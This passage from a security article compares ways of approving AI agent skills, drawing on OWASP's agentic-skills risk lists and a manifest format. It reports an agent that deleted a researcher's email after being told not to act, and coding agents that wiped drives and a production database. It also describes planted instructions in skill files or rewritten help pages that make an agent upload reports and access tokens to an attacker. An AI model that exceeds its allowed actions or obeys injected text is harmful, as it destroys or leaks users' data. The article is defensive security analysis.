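On average, though, about 17 reports would reach the attacker before the user noticed or the 40 sessions ended. With a 50% chance of noticing each time, the average is about one. Both figures assume that the user is equally likely to notice at every request. In practice, someone who has approved the new address once will probably find it familiar the next time, so the real averages would be higher.

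The user can't recall reports once they are uploaded, so noticing the problem at a later request only limits how many more leave. The first bad upload also contains the access token, which the attacker can use until the user revokes it, perhaps to download the reports already in the account. The first request therefore matters most, and a form of approval that prompts the user often but rarely gets a careful answer suits this skill poorly.

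### A style guide and a skill that deletes servers

A prose style guide needs much less approval. Suppose a skill contains only a company's rules for spelling and tone, and the user activates it as often as send-report. Confirming each activation would again produce 120 requests, even though a mistake usually results in a badly worded draft that the user can correct. Version-bound approval is enough for the guide itself. If the company revises its rules four times in that period, the user gets five requests in total.

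The host should still confirm uploads and other sensitive steps while the style guide is active, because a skill without scripts can do harm through the agent's tools. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, cites Snyk's finding that three lines of text in a SKILL.md file were enough to steal SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers. The style guide's manifest is easy to write because the guide needs no network, shell or credentials.

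A skill that finds and deletes unused cloud servers needs a confirmation before each deletion. Its targets are different every time, so a manifest can't list them in advance and the user can't review them when approving the install. A session grant is risky because a user who approves the deletion of one test server might unknowingly allow the deletion of a customer database an hour later. The confirmation request should name every server and disk to be deleted. If the skill deletes ten at once, one request with ten names is better than ten requests.

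If the user runs this skill once a week, the requests are rare, but at the same invented rate half the wrong deletions would still go through. The skill therefore needs another safeguard. The user could give it a credential that works only on test servers, or have the cloud service keep deleted servers for a week, which would leave time to notice a wrong deletion and undo it.

OWASP describes a similar danger, in which someone plants instructions that make a database skill with an administrator's credentials wipe a company's data. It also says that a skill allowed to read a database may be made to delete data from it, because the host checks permission for the tool call and not the intention behind it. In one real case it cites, Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, and the agent deleted a large amount of email before she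 could stop it.

Permission systems don't always prevent this kind of loss. Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* counts nine public incidents with coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, including wiped drives and a deleted production database. None involved a malicious skill, and in at least three the permission system was on but failed. Adversa AI sells security services for AI systems and chose which incidents to count, but its cases support limiting what the agent's credentials can do in addition to asking the user for approval.

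### How OWASP's recommendations compare

Version 0.5 of OWASP's list, from June 2026, recommends human approval mainly at installation and when a skill changes. It recommends that companies treat skills as software that needs a security review, approve every installation, and have a person approve every update. It also recommends pinning each skill to a hash and keeping a record of who installed it. For send-report, this amounts to version-bound approval, which would catch the edit to SKILL.md but not the change to the help page.

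The list also recommends that hosts enforce permissions while a skill runs, and that network permissions name specific domains. This fits the worked example, where a manifest that named the address could stop both attacks, while one that allowed "network" stopped neither. But OWASP's own example of a secure backup skill for OpenClaw declares only `network:outbound`, without naming a domain, which would let send-report's bad upload through.

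OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* is more precise. It proposes one manifest for all hosts, with a list of allowed domains and a rule that denies the rest. Part of the manifest for send-report could look like this (the values are invented):

```
permissions:
  files:
    read:
      - reports/latest.docx
  network:
    allow:
      - api.reports.example
    deny: "*"
  shell: false
risk_tier: L2
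content_hash: "sha256:7be1..."
```

The hash covers the complete skill package, so the format combines the two measures that worked best for send-report. However, the sample manifest has no entry for credentials or environment variables, so a reviewer couldn't tell from it that the skill uses an access token. The format is also still a proposal and protects nobody unless hosts enforce it. Pandey and colleagues note that several of OWASP's recommendations depend on a manifest that a reviewer can inspect, which most published skills don't have.

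No measure in version 0.5 calls for a person to confirm each use of a skill or each sensitive action. The closest measures cover only two cases. A host should get the user's explicit review before it runs a skill's "Prerequisites" section, which may contain installation commands, and should ask before a skill in a project folder overrides another one. The lack of step confirmation matters little for send-report if the host enforces the address list. For the skill that deletes servers, it means the user has no chance to see which servers will be deleted.

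The format's risk tiers run from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive), so a host could fill this gap by asking for confirmation before every action of an L3 skill. But the skill's author chooses the tier, and OWASP warns that a malicious author could label a destructive skill L0. OWASP suggests comparing the tier with the permissions in the manifest. That comparison might not expose the deletion skill, because a skill that only lists servers could need access to the same cloud provider's domain.

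OWASP published version 1.0 of its top 10 agentic skills risks on 17 August 2026. *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (Ankerholz, 2026) lists the fifth risk as "Untrusted External Instructions", meaning that a skill sends the agent to a page or remote file that can change. In version 0.5, the fifth risk was about unsafe ways of loading a skill's files.

Adversa AI, whose researchers reviewed version 1.0 before publication, describes a case much like the rewritten help page. The recommended controls are to copy outside text into the signed package, or to record its hash and check it every time the skill loads. The check should fail if the page is missing or redirects to an unreviewed page. With this check, send-report would stop before the upload even if its manifest allowed the whole network.

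Adversa AI also says that a skill that was safe enough with one model may be exploitable with a weaker one, because an agent's resistance to planted instructions depends on its model. Neither hash would reveal a change of model, since no file or page is edited. If a host switched to a weaker model to save money, send-report could become more likely to obey a malicious instruction in the report it reads. The address list would still apply, because the host enforces it regardless of the model.
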